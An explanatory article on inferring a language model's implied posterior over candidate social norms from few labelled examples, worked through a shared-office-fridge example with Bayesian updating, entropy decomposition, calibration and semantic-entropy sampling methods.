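# Measuring a language model's uncertainty over candidate norms after a few examples

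## Norms, labelled cases and the idea of an implied posterior

A norm is a rule about which actions a group permits. People who join a group rarely get its norms in writing, so they infer them from examples, and a few examples usually fit several norms. A language model is in a similar position when it is given a few actions labelled "permitted" or "violation" and asked about a new one. Researchers want to know how much weight the model gives each norm that still fits, and whether those weights change as they should when another example is added.

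Take an office with a shared fridge. A newcomer sees someone take a colleague's labelled yoghurt without asking, and a bystander calls that a violation. The offence may have been taking another person's food, taking food with a label on it, or not asking. It may also have been a combination, if other people's food is fair game for anyone who asks. That makes four candidate norms, meaning norms that a learner treats as possible explanations of the verdict:

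- the ownership norm: nobody takes food that belongs to someone else;
- the label norm: nobody takes food that carries a label;
- the asking norm: nobody takes food without asking first, shared milk included;
- the consent norm: nobody takes someone else's food without asking first.

All four agree about the yoghurt. They come apart on other actions.

| Action | Ownership | Label | Asking | Consent |
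|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a colleague's labelled yoghurt without asking | violation | violation | violation | violation |
| Takes a colleague's labelled yoghurt after asking | violation | violation | permitted | permitted |
| Takes a colleague's unlabelled yoghurt without asking | violation | permitted | violation | violation |
| Takes the shared, unlabelled milk without asking | permitted | permitted | violation | permitted |

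A labelled case is an action together with its verdict. A probe case is an action that an experimenter gives the model without a verdict, to find out which norm the model is using.

Research on norm learning uses much the same definition. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) treats a norm as a function that takes a record of someone's behaviour and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the classification is public and backed by sanctions, and that the forbidden action remains physically possible. Its test uses 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, so that a model cannot succeed by recalling customs from its training text. In the fridge example, by contrast, the training text probably included many complaints about stolen lunches, so the model already gives some norms more weight than others before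 the first case.

People handle this sort of ambiguity fairly well. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 participants in the United States short stories about returning a cafeteria tray and about littering. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist when someone in the story broke it, and more likely again if an onlooker then objected. The predictions of three Bayesian models, which used participants' answers to other questions as inputs, had correlations of between 0.83 and 0.98 with participants' judgements about norms and desires. This close fit rests on a small set of judgements about two familiar norms.

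### Bayes' rule

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, the weight it gives each candidate norm before it sees any labelled cases. For each norm it then works out a likelihood, the probability that the verdicts would have come out as they did if that norm held. Multiplying prior by likelihood, and rescaling so that the weights sum to one, gives the posterior, the weights after the cases. In symbols, with $n$ for a norm and $D$ for the labelled cases:

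$$P(n \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid n)\,P(n)}{\sum_{n'} P(D \mid n')\,P(n')}$$

The yoghurt case has the same likelihood under all four norms, so it doesn't change their relative weights. It is evidence only against norms outside the list, such as "anything goes". Suppose the newcomer next sees someone ask for a colleague's labelled yoghurt, take it, and get the verdict "permitted". The ownership norm and the label norm forbid that, so the case has zero likelihood under them, or a small likelihood if bystanders sometimes get a verdict wrong. Their weight shifts to the asking norm and the consent norm, in proportion to the weights those two already had.

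A learner can apply the rule to all the cases together or to one case at a time. In the stepwise version, the posterior after one case becomes the prior for the next. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses this version in its experiments. Both methods give the same posterior if the cases are independent given the true hypothesis, and the order of the cases then does not matter either.

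With four candidate norms, the sum in the denominator is trivial to compute. Real groups have many norms at the same time, and Oldenburg and Tan point out that an exact posterior then has to cover every subset of the possible norms. Twenty possible norms give more than a million subsets, so they use an approximation. A short fixed list is a simplification, but it lets an experimenter exactly calculate the reference posterior, which is the one Bayes' rule gives for the same cases the model saw.

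### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside its network that training adjusts until the probabilities fit a very large body of writing.

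The program can pick the most probable token every time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Temperature, written $T$, controls how random the draw is. If $z_w$ is the score of token $w$, then

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z_w/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely answer, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. If a model gives "violation" 0.8 and "permitted" 0.2 at temperature 1, the same scores give "violation" about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and 0.67 at temperature 2. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* illustrate the two extremes with the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues it with "the capital of France", and unrestricted sampling with "accordion Tuesday gravel".

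A model with only this training, called a base model, just continues text. If asked about the fridge, it might write three more questions about fridges. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good answers, which is called instruction tuning. They often follow this with reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers that people or automatic checks prefer. After this further training, the next-token probabilities no longer reflect only how such a text would usually continue.

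Many current models also write out reasoning before they answer, so the probability of the final word depends on that reasoning. A model that has written "so the rule must be about labels" may give the matching verdict a probability near 1, even if another run from the same prompt would have concluded that the rule was about asking. Much of the uncertainty about the norm can therefore be in which reasoning the model writes, and the probability of the final word doesn't reflect it.

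### In-context learning as implicit inference

Labelled cases in a prompt change a model's answers without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) contrasts it with in-weights learning, which happens during training. In-context learning was a surprise because nobody had trained the early models to learn from examples in a prompt.

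Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed an explanation, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to read the ability in Bayesian terms. Their illustration is a prompt that runs "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", which the model GPT-3 completes with "Polish". Documents tend to stick to one thing, such as a short biography that moves from name to nationality to occupation. A model that predicts the next word of such documents well has to work out from the opening lines what kind of document it is in. Xie and colleagues call that hidden kind a concept. When a prompt strings examples together, the same habit picks out the concept they share, and the prediction is an average over concepts:

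$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The second factor is a posterior. If it concentrates on one concept as examples accumulate, the model has in effect learned the task.

The proof covers an idealised case in which each concept is a hidden Markov model (a statistical process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step) and the language model has fitted its training distribution perfectly. The training text must include the right concept, and that concept must be distinct enough from the others to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, since ordinary documents do not string unrelated examples together. Under these conditions, the prediction error becomes optimal as the number of examples grows. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial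 text generated this way. The networks learned in context, but less well when the text lacked the shared-concept structure. Their accuracy also varied with the order of the examples, which fits poorly with the order-free updating described above.

The proposal also applies to the fridge example if we replace "concept" with "norm". The model's probability of answering "violation" for a new action would be the probability of "violation" under each candidate norm, multiplied by that norm's posterior weight and summed over all the norms. This sum is the predictive probability for any kind of learner. Whether large commercial models behave this way is an empirical question. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes a coherence test that modern models fail, and passing it is a necessary condition for Bayesian learning.

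### Why the posterior has to be inferred

Even if the proposal were right, nobody could look up the posterior inside the model, because the network holds billions of numbers and no entry for "probability of the label norm". Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out more generally that a model's degree of belief, if it has one, "cannot be read off the model's weights". They treat it as an ideal to test the outputs against and do not assume that it exists. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, likewise use a model's "beliefs" to mean the probability estimates it gives when asked, whatever lies behind them.

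A model's outputs can supply an implied posterior, which is the set of weights over candidate norms that would account for those outputs. Suppose a model that has seen only the yoghurt case gives "violation" a probability of 0.5 for the yoghurt taken after asking, 0.7 for the unlabelled yoghurt and 0.1 for the shared milk. In the table above, only the asking norm forbids taking the milk, so it gets a weight of 0.1. Only the label norm permits taking the unlabelled yoghurt, so it gets 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Only the ownership and label norms forbid taking the yoghurt after asking, so their weights add up to 0.5 and ownership gets 0.2. The consent norm gets the remaining 0.4. One probe case would not be enough to find these weights, because many weightings produce the same prediction for a single case.

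If the 0.5 were 0.2 and the rest stayed the same, the ownership norm would need a weight of minus 0.1, so no posterior over these four norms could yield those answers. Either the model is using a norm that is not on the list, or its answers do not come from weighing norms in this way.

A readout is a procedure that turns a model's outputs into an implied posterior. Three readouts are common. Sampling means asking the model the same question many times and counting how often each norm or verdict comes up. Reading token probabilities means using the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, such as the letters A to D standing for the four norms. Asking for stated confidence means having the model write a percentage next to each norm.

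Each readout depends on an assumption that may fail. Matta and colleagues note that sampling measures variation in the model's answers, which comes from random decoding. This variation equals uncertainty about the world only if the model produces each answer at a rate equal to the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. They call this assumption sampling faithfulness and say most work leaves it unstated. Asking a model to rate an answer, whether in a written number or in the probability of the word "true", avoids this assumption but requires the model to have accurate access to its own uncertainty.

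### Calibration and correct updating

Most research on model confidence addresses a different question, whether confidence matches accuracy. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Results are mixed. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models were well calibrated on factual questions when confidence was estimated by sampling, but that instruction tuning with reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering both break this calibration. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average.

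Neither finding shows how a model moves weight between the ownership norm and the label norm. The simplest reason, given by Matta and colleagues, is that a model that reports 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence carries no information about any particular answer.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, show what this means when evidence accumulates. They consider problems that a model meets several times with different amounts of evidence. Let $c$ be its confidence and $p^*$ its actual chance of answering correctly. For problem $i$, seen in $m_i$ states of evidence, the mean squared gap between the two splits into two parts:

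$$\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\big[(\bar c_i-\bar p^*_i)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\frac{1}{2m_i^2}\sum_{s,t}\delta_{st}^2\Big]$$

The bars denote averages over a problem's states, and $\delta_{st}$ is the change in confidence between states $s$ and $t$ minus the change in the chance of success. Calibration does not limit the second part of the error. For example, a model might name the right fridge norm 25% of the time after one case and every time after four, but report 62.5% confidence at both points. Over many such offices, 62.5% of its answers are right, so it is calibrated. The first part of its error is zero, and the second is about 0.14 because its confidence did not change when it saw more cases.

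Even if a model's confidence in the label norm matched its success rate perfectly, that confidence would not determine a full posterior. A model with well-calibrated 40% confidence in the label norm could divide the other 60% among the remaining norms in any way.

Someone can also update correctly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose only labels mattered at the newcomer's last office, so she gives the label norm a prior of 0.9. Bayes' rule keeps it at 0.9 after the yoghurt case, so she has updated correctly. But if only a quarter of offices have that norm, she will be badly overconfident across offices. Filbry and colleagues call calibration "an external and orthogonal criterion" for this reason, and they fix the prior in their own tests so that they measure only the updating. Atwell and colleagues instead ask the model for its own prior and likelihoods and check whether its later answer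 follows from them. They can do this even for moral judgements with no agreed right answer.

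## How a Bayesian norm learner's uncertainty changes with each case

The fridge example is small enough to work through by hand. In this version, every case concerns food that belongs to someone else. The asking norm and the consent norm agree about all such food, so the list needs only one of them, and the free place goes to the possibility that there is no rule at all. The four candidate norms are now:

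- the ownership norm, $h_1$: never take another's food;
- the label norm, $h_2$: never take another's labelled food;
- the consent norm, $h_3$: never take another's food without asking;
- the open-fridge norm, $h_4$: anything may be taken.

The learner gives each norm a prior probability of 0.25. It assumes that bystanders sometimes make mistakes, so a verdict agrees with the true norm with probability 0.9. After each verdict, the learner multiplies each norm's probability by 0.9 if the norm predicts that verdict and by 0.1 if it doesn't, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

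The newcomer sees three cases:

1. Someone takes labelled food without asking. Verdict: violation.
2. Someone takes unlabelled food without asking. Verdict: violation.
3. Someone takes labelled food after asking. Verdict: permitted.

Norm entropy measures how spread out the weights are:

$$H(n \mid D) = -\sum_n P(n \mid D)\,\log_2 P(n \mid D)$$

Four equally weighted norms give 2 bits, two equally weighted norms give 1 bit, and a single certain norm gives 0.

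| After | Ownership | Label | Consent | Open fridge | Norm entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Case 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Case 2 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 1.29 |
| Case 3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

Case 1 counts only against the open-fridge norm, because the other three forbid the action. Case 2 counts against the label norm. The ownership norm and the consent norm remain equally probable until case 3, which multiplies the odds between them by nine.

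Suppose a fourth person takes labelled food after asking, and this time the bystander calls it a violation. This verdict cancels the third, so the weights go back to what they were after case 2, and norm entropy rises from 0.63 to 1.29 bits.

The fourth verdict, "violation", correctly raises the learner's norm entropy from 0.63 to 1.29 bits. Bayes' rule guarantees only that entropy falls on average, over the verdicts the learner thinks possible. Before the fourth verdict, the learner gave "permitted" a probability of 0.81 and "violation" 0.19. "Permitted" would have lowered entropy to 0.20 bits, so the weighted average over the two verdicts is 0.41 bits, below the initial 0.63. An experimenter who expected a language model to become more certain with every example would wrongly mark it down for becoming less certain after a contradictory one.

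### Uncertainty about the norm and uncertainty about the next verdict

Suppose the next person takes unlabelled food after asking. Only the ownership norm forbids this, so if $w_1$ is that norm's weight, the predictive probability of "violation" is $0.9\,w_1 + 0.1\,(1 - w_1)$. This probability is 0.30 before any cases, 0.36 after the first, 0.48 after the second and 0.18 after the third.

After case 2, the learner is more certain about the norm but less certain about the verdict on this action. Case 2 nearly eliminated the label norm, which permits the action, and about half of the weight that norm lost went to the ownership norm, which forbids it. The two norms that still have substantial weight therefore disagree about the verdict.

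The entropy of the predicted verdict $y$ for an action $x$ has two parts:

$$H[y \mid x, D] = \sum_n P(n \mid D)\,H[y \mid x, n] \;+\; I[y; n \mid x, D]$$

The sum is the aleatoric part, the average entropy the verdict would still have if the norm were known. In this example, every norm predicts its own verdict with probability 0.9, so the aleatoric part is always 0.47 bits. The remaining term, the mutual information between the verdict and the norm, is the epistemic part. It equals the learner's expected reduction in norm entropy from observing the verdict.

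| After | Probability of "violation" | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Case 1 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Case 2 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Case 3 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Norm entropy describes all the learner's weights, whereas the epistemic part depends on the action in question. After case 2 the learner still has 1.29 bits of norm entropy, but the epistemic part is only 0.01 bits for another person taking labelled food without asking, because nearly all the weight is on norms that forbid this. A language model could therefore answer one question about the fridge confidently and consistently while being quite unsure which norm applies.

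### How the answer depends on label noise and on the list of norms

The figure of 0.9 was an assumption. If bystanders were always right, or right only 70% of the time, the same three cases would lead to these results:

| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Weight of the consent norm | Norm entropy (bits) | Probability of "violation" for unlabelled food taken after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
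| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 1.64 | 0.40 |

A learner that assumes perfect verdicts becomes certain after three cases, but it cannot update on the contradictory fourth case. That case gives every norm a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

The assumed noise also changes how much of the uncertainty counts as epistemic. With 30% noise, the predictive entropy for the new case after case 2 is 0.99 bits, almost the same as before, but 0.88 bits are aleatoric and only 0.11 epistemic. A learner may give "violation" a probability near one half because it splits its probability between two norms or because it assumes the verdicts are noisy. That probability alone does not show which, but answers to several probe cases may.

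A missing candidate norm does more damage. If the consent norm is removed and the other three each start with a prior of one third, the ownership norm has a weight of 0.82 after the same three cases. The probability of "violation" for unlabelled food taken after asking is then 0.75, compared with 0.18 under the full list. Norm entropy still falls from 1.58 to 0.87 bits, so it doesn't reveal that the true norm is absent. The probability assigned to each verdict beforehand is a better warning sign. For the third verdict, it was 0.11 under the short list and 0.48 under the full list. After another case like the third, the ownership norm and the open-fridge norm each have a weight of 0.47, although neither describes an office where people simply have to ask.

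Adding a norm can also mislead. If the asking norm goes back on the list with the consent norm, and each of the five norms has a prior of 0.2, no case about other people's food can separate the asking norm from the consent norm. After case 3, each has a probability of 0.47, and norm entropy is 1.33 bits instead of 0.63. The predictive probability for the new case hardly changes, from 0.18 to 0.14. Norm entropy is higher because the list draws a finer distinction, not because the learner is less able to judge what people may do with a colleague's food. A language model's norm entropy can be meaningfully compared with the reference posterior's only if both use the same list.

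### When the examples are all violations

The calculation so far takes the actions as given and treats only the verdicts as evidence. That suits a newcomer who watches whatever happens at the fridge. In much teaching, though, parents and colleagues mostly point out what someone has done wrong. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that a rational learner should read such examples narrowly, applying what statisticians call the size principle.

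A review of Nichols's later book on the subject, May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided die is the most likely. Each particular number has a one in six chance on that die and a one in ten chance on the largest, so over 12 rolls the smaller die is ahead by a factor of about 460. Norms work the same way if the examples are random draws from the actions that the norm forbids. If a norm forbids $|h|$ kinds of action, all equally common, then

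$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

for $n$ examples that the norm forbids, and zero if it permits any of them.

In the fridge example, another person's food may be labelled or unlabelled, and the taker may or may not have asked, which makes four kinds of action. The ownership norm forbids all four, and the consent norm forbids the two in which the taker didn't ask. If a colleague lists violations at random and never errs, each example of taking without asking is twice as likely under the consent norm as under the ownership norm. After cases 1 and 2, the consent norm would be four times as probable as the ownership norm, even without an example of a permitted action, whereas the original learner considered the two equally probable. An experimenter who shows a language model only violations therefore has to decide which calculation to use for the reference posterior, and should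 explain in the prompt how the examples were chosen.

Nichols and his co-authors applied the principle to the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes their experiments. Participants who saw violations in which someone's action caused an outcome extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent the outcome. They included omissions only when the examples did. The blogger accepts that this makes sense for arbitrary rules, but objects that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary. Someone who asks what a rule is for can extend it to other cases where the same purpose applies, even if the examples didn't include them. In Bayesian terms, the rule's purpose is information beyond the labelled cases, and a likelihood based only on how many actions a norm forbids leaves it out.

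In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017), participants inferred the narrow rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. One example favours a narrow rule only by the ratio of the two rules' sizes, so a prior in favour of such rules may well have contributed. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people acquire this prior from experience, as a general belief about what rules are usually like, or an "overhypothesis". In one of their studies, participants first learned either three rules against causing an outcome or three rules against allowing one. Those in the second group were more likely to think that a new rule also prohibited allowing an outcome. Three such rules had a stronger effect than one. A learner's prior for the fridge can thus depend on the other norms it has met, even ones unrelated to food.

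*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) gives the most direct numerical comparison between people and the size principle. The researchers showed 480 adults an island inhabited by two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. A video showed four members of one group doing something, such as wearing a ribbon, and labelled each of them as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a member of the other group who did the same thing was breaking it too. The researchers varied the sampled group's share of the island's population. If that group is only a fifth of the population and the rule covers everyone, four violations in a row from that group would be a strange coincidence. The researchers also tested 120 children aged five to eight, who saw either the 20% or the 80% version.

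With equal priors, the model's posterior for the inclusive rule is $\beta^4/(1+\beta^4)$, where $\beta$ is the sampled group's share of the population. The last column below, calculated from the same formula, shows what prior odds in favour of an inclusive rule would reproduce the adults' answers.

| Sampled group's share | Model's prediction | Adults who applied the rule to the other group | Children who did | Prior odds needed for the adults' rate |
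|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.52 | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 | – | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.55 | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 | – | about 2 to 1 |

Adults and children aged seven and eight moved in the predicted direction, but younger children applied the rule to everyone regardless of group size. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap between the predictions and the answers to a prior in favour of inclusive rules, but leave open the possibility that it comes from how people update. The last column suggests that a prior can't fully explain the gap, because no single value fits all the conditions. People's answers seem to have changed much less with group size than the formula predicts, perhaps because some people ignored group size.

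The comparison also compares a proportion of people with a probability. This is fair if each participant chooses each rule with the probability they assign to it. If every participant had instead used the model's posterior and chosen the likelier rule, nobody would have chosen the inclusive one in the first three conditions. The same problem arises when researchers count a language model's sampled answers.

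### Inferring norms from behaviour

In many groups nobody announces verdicts, so the newcomer must learn from behaviour alone. Behaviour is weaker evidence than a verdict because people may act for reasons unrelated to any norm. Someone who leaves a colleague's yoghurt alone may be following a norm or may dislike yoghurt.

The shared-constraint model of norms that Tan and Ong tested includes desires as well as norms. Because a norm applies to everyone present, whereas a desire belongs to one person, observations of different people can add up to evidence for the norm. A version with norms but no desires correlated with participants' judgements at only 0.38 for the tray story and 0.46 for the littering story, far below the versions that had both.

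Those full versions differed in how norms and desires combine. In the first, norms shape what people want and also affect behaviour directly. In the second, norms and desires are independent, and in the third, norms affect behaviour only through desires. Participants' answers about the separate components contradicted the second and third versions in both stories. Yet for the tray story, these two predicted the final judgements slightly better than the first, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.98 against 0.94. A close match to a person's posterior is therefore weak evidence about how that person reached it, and the same is true for a language model whose answers resemble a reference posterior.

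Oldenburg and Tan put Bayesian norm learners into a simulated world in which agents gather apples, clean a river whose pollution slows the apples' growth, and pay each other for the work. One newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five norms, and had 300 time steps to learn them from a list of 68 possible norms. It learned most of the five. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that learners without explicit rules need. One exception was a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, which reached an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, so payment often failed, and the newcomer treated the failures as evidence against the duty.

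The newcomer also accepted many norms that nobody held. By the end it had given a probability of at least 0.95 to 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That implies it accepted about 13 norms, of which about four were real. Some of the false ones came from coincidences in the environment. For example, the agents cleaned the river regularly, so nobody moved while it was very dirty, and the newcomer concluded that moving then was forbidden.

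Others were near-duplicates of real norms, caused by a shortcut in the calculation. Computing an exact posterior over sets of norms took too much computing power, so the learner updated each norm separately, as if no other norm could be in force. In the fridge example, the same shortcut would compare each norm separately with the possibility that the office has no rule. Case 1 would then raise the ownership, label and consent norms from 0.25 to 0.75 each. In the full calculation, evidence that the consent norm explains the verdicts lowers the probability of the others, an effect known as explaining away. Probabilities elicited from a language model one norm at a time also need not sum to one, and there is no reason they should if several norms could hold together.

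### Norms that nobody has listed in advance

A fixed list is convenient, but a real office might have a norm that no experimenter thought of, such as "ask unless it's past its date". Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, gets around this by having a language model write the list. The method has four steps:

1. A language model reads the examples and proposes tens to hundreds of possible rules in English.
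2. The program removes duplicates, and a language model translates each rule into computer code that tests whether an item fits.
3. The program weights each rule by a prior times the likelihood of the examples.
4. To predict a new item, it adds up the weights of the rules that the item satisfies.

The language model can propose candidate rules without identifying the right one. Ellis tested the method on the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers from a hidden set and rate how likely other numbers are to belong. After 16 alone, the set might be even numbers, square numbers or powers of two. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are nearly sure it is powers of two. The size principle explains why. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and only seven powers of two, so the four examples favour powers of two over even numbers by a factor of about 2,600 if no example is a mistake.

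The method came very close to people's average ratings when it used 50 to 100 proposed rules and a prior that Ellis fitted to other human ratings. An earlier model of the same game had needed more than 5,000 hypotheses. The ratings came from only eight people, so the result is good evidence that the method works but weaker evidence about how people in general think. GPT-4, then a leading model, gave quite different ratings when Ellis asked it directly whether a number belonged. The rules a language model proposes can therefore lead to different predictions than its direct answers.

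The approximation is good only if the language model proposes most of the rules that have substantial weight in the full posterior. The missing-norm problem therefore applies here too. If the model never proposes "without asking", reweighting the rules it did propose cannot give the consent norm any weight.

Piriyakulkij and Ellis (2024), in *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning*, reduce this risk by revising the rules as evidence arrives. Their system plays a version of Zendo, a game where players build arrangements of coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule. It tracks 25 candidate rules. After each result, it reweights them, has a language model rewrite some of the worst to fit the new result better, and resamples the pool, which duplicates strong rules and drops weak ones.

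The prior in this system is inversely proportional to the number of words in a rule. For the four fridge norms as worded above, it would favour "never take another's food" over "never take another's food without asking" by six to four, and the consent norm would finish at 0.83 instead of 0.88 after the three cases. The likelihood allows a 10% chance that an arrangement that breaks the rule is still a positive example. An arrangement that fits the rule is a positive example only with some probability, which the system estimates for each rule.

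The system chooses its own experiments by how much each result is expected to change its weights, which is the epistemic part of the predictive entropy. In the fridge example after case 2, the same criterion would choose a case where food is taken after asking, with an expected gain of about 0.53 bits, over a repeat of case 1, with an expected gain of 0.01 bits.

Piriyakulkij and Ellis compared their system with 30 people on nine hidden rules. The system explained 66% of the variation in people's accuracy. That dropped to 9% when it used hard rules instead of fuzzy ones, and to 15% when it considered all the results together instead of revising as it went. GPT-4 Turbo, used without an explicit set of hypotheses, explained 12%. These percentages are based on 18 data points, two for each rule.

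However, a good model of people may not provide a good reference posterior. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever the order of the cases, but a system that revises a small pool of rules one result at a time can depend on the order. Piriyakulkij and Ellis say that their procedure "does not provably target the true posterior". If a language model weighted the rules differently from such a system, either could be wrong. A short list of rules whose posterior can be computed exactly is safer for testing updating, though less realistic.

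### Two kinds of reference posterior

An experimenter can fix the prior, the label noise and the list of norms, as in the fridge calculation, and compute the reference posterior from them. Filbry and colleagues fix the prior in this way. A model that reaches 0.88 for the consent norm after case 3 matches the reference posterior, but a model that misses it may have updated correctly from a different prior. Suppose its training text has given it a prior of 0.7 for the ownership norm and 0.1 for each of the others. Correct updating then takes it to 0.55 for the consent norm, which looks far too cautious when compared with the reference posterior. The prompt can state the prior, but then the test also measures whether the model accepts it.

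Measuring the change in the odds partly solves this problem. Case 3 should multiply the odds of the consent norm against the ownership norm by nine, whatever the prior. With the prior just described, the odds rise from 1:7 to 9:7. The factor of nine still depends on the assumed noise.

The alternative is a self-derived posterior, which the experimenter computes from the model's own stated prior and likelihoods, as Atwell and colleagues do. Tan and Ong did something similar with people, but within each story, the participants who gave the final judgements were not the ones who gave the priors and likelihoods. Their comparison therefore shows that the average answers were consistent with each other, but not that any one participant was coherent. A language model can supply all of these numbers itself, in separate conversations if necessary.

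A self-derived posterior doesn't require a correct prior, so it tests only coherence, and a model with an absurd prior can pass. It is also sensitive to errors in the stated probabilities used to compute it. If a model's stated accuracy for verdicts is 80% but its other answers reflect 90%, the computed weight of the consent norm after case 3 drops from 0.88 to 0.73, and a coherent model appears to overreact.

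The two standards can also disagree about the same answer. Suppose a model states a prior of 0.7 for the ownership norm, accepts the 10% noise, and then gives the consent norm a probability of 0.88. This matches the experimenter's posterior exactly, but the model's own prior and the noise rate imply 0.55.

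## Sampling the model repeatedly

An experimenter can treat a model's repeated answers as draws from its implied posterior over norms. One method is to ask the model many times which norm applies and count the answers. Another is to have it extend the list of labelled cases many times and check which norm each extension fits. Both methods need only the text the model writes, so they work on commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. They also capture differences in reasoning between runs.

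### Counting the norms that a model names

Suppose an experimenter shows a model the three fridge cases and asks for the rule in 20 separate conversations, so that no answer affects another. A model that named norms in proportion to the reference posterior would name the consent norm about 18 times and the ownership norm about twice. The label norm and the open-fridge norm would usually not come up. The experimenter uses each norm's share of the answers as its weight and calculates norm entropy from these weights.

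Counting is simple when the prompt offers four lettered options. When the model answers in its own words, the experimenter first has to decide which answers state the same norm. "Ask before you take someone's food" and "other people's food is off limits unless they agree" should count as one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed a way to do this in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), and called the result semantic entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) sets out the usual procedure:

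1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning.
3. Calculate the entropy over the groups.

To group the answers, a smaller language model checks whether one entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. An answer joins an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new group.

A group's weight can be the total probability that the model gave to the answers in it, or simply the group's share of the samples. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) calls the version based on shares discrete semantic entropy, and the fridge example uses this version. Kuhn and his co-authors used the probabilities, and estimated the entropy over the set of groups $C$ as

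$$-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i=1}^{|C|}\log p(C_i \mid x)$$

They described this estimate as unbiased. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) disputes that, because the formula is correct only if the groups in the sum are drawn at random, with common groups appearing more often. As written, the formula counts a rare group as much as a common one. If the sample contains all four fridge norms, the formula gives 4.1 bits for the posterior after three cases. The correct figure is 0.63 bits, and the uncertainty over four norms cannot exceed 2 bits.

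The test for whether two answers mean the same thing can also distort the entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) argues that two-way entailment is all or nothing, so a small extra detail can put an answer in a new group. If half the consent answers added "even if you plan to replace it" and formed their own group, norm entropy would rise from 0.63 to 1.51 bits, although the model would be no less sure about the norm. The paper proposes dropping the groups and measuring the average similarity between the answers' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. This measures spread but doesn't give a weight for each norm, so an experimenter can't compare it with a reference posterior.

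*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps the groups but forms them by the distance between embeddings. This may work badly for norms, because "never take another's food without asking" and "never take another's food, even after asking" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared grouping by a large language model, by an entailment model and by embeddings with a human rater's grouping. All three methods scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on scales where 1 is perfect agreement, and none was best on every measure.

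### Grouping norms by their verdicts

An experimenter can instead group norms by what they forbid. The experimenter presents each norm the model named in a fresh conversation, along with a set of probe cases, and groups the norms that produce the same verdicts. Translating the rules into computer code, as Ellis does, is a stricter way to compare them, because the code always returns the same verdict for the same case.

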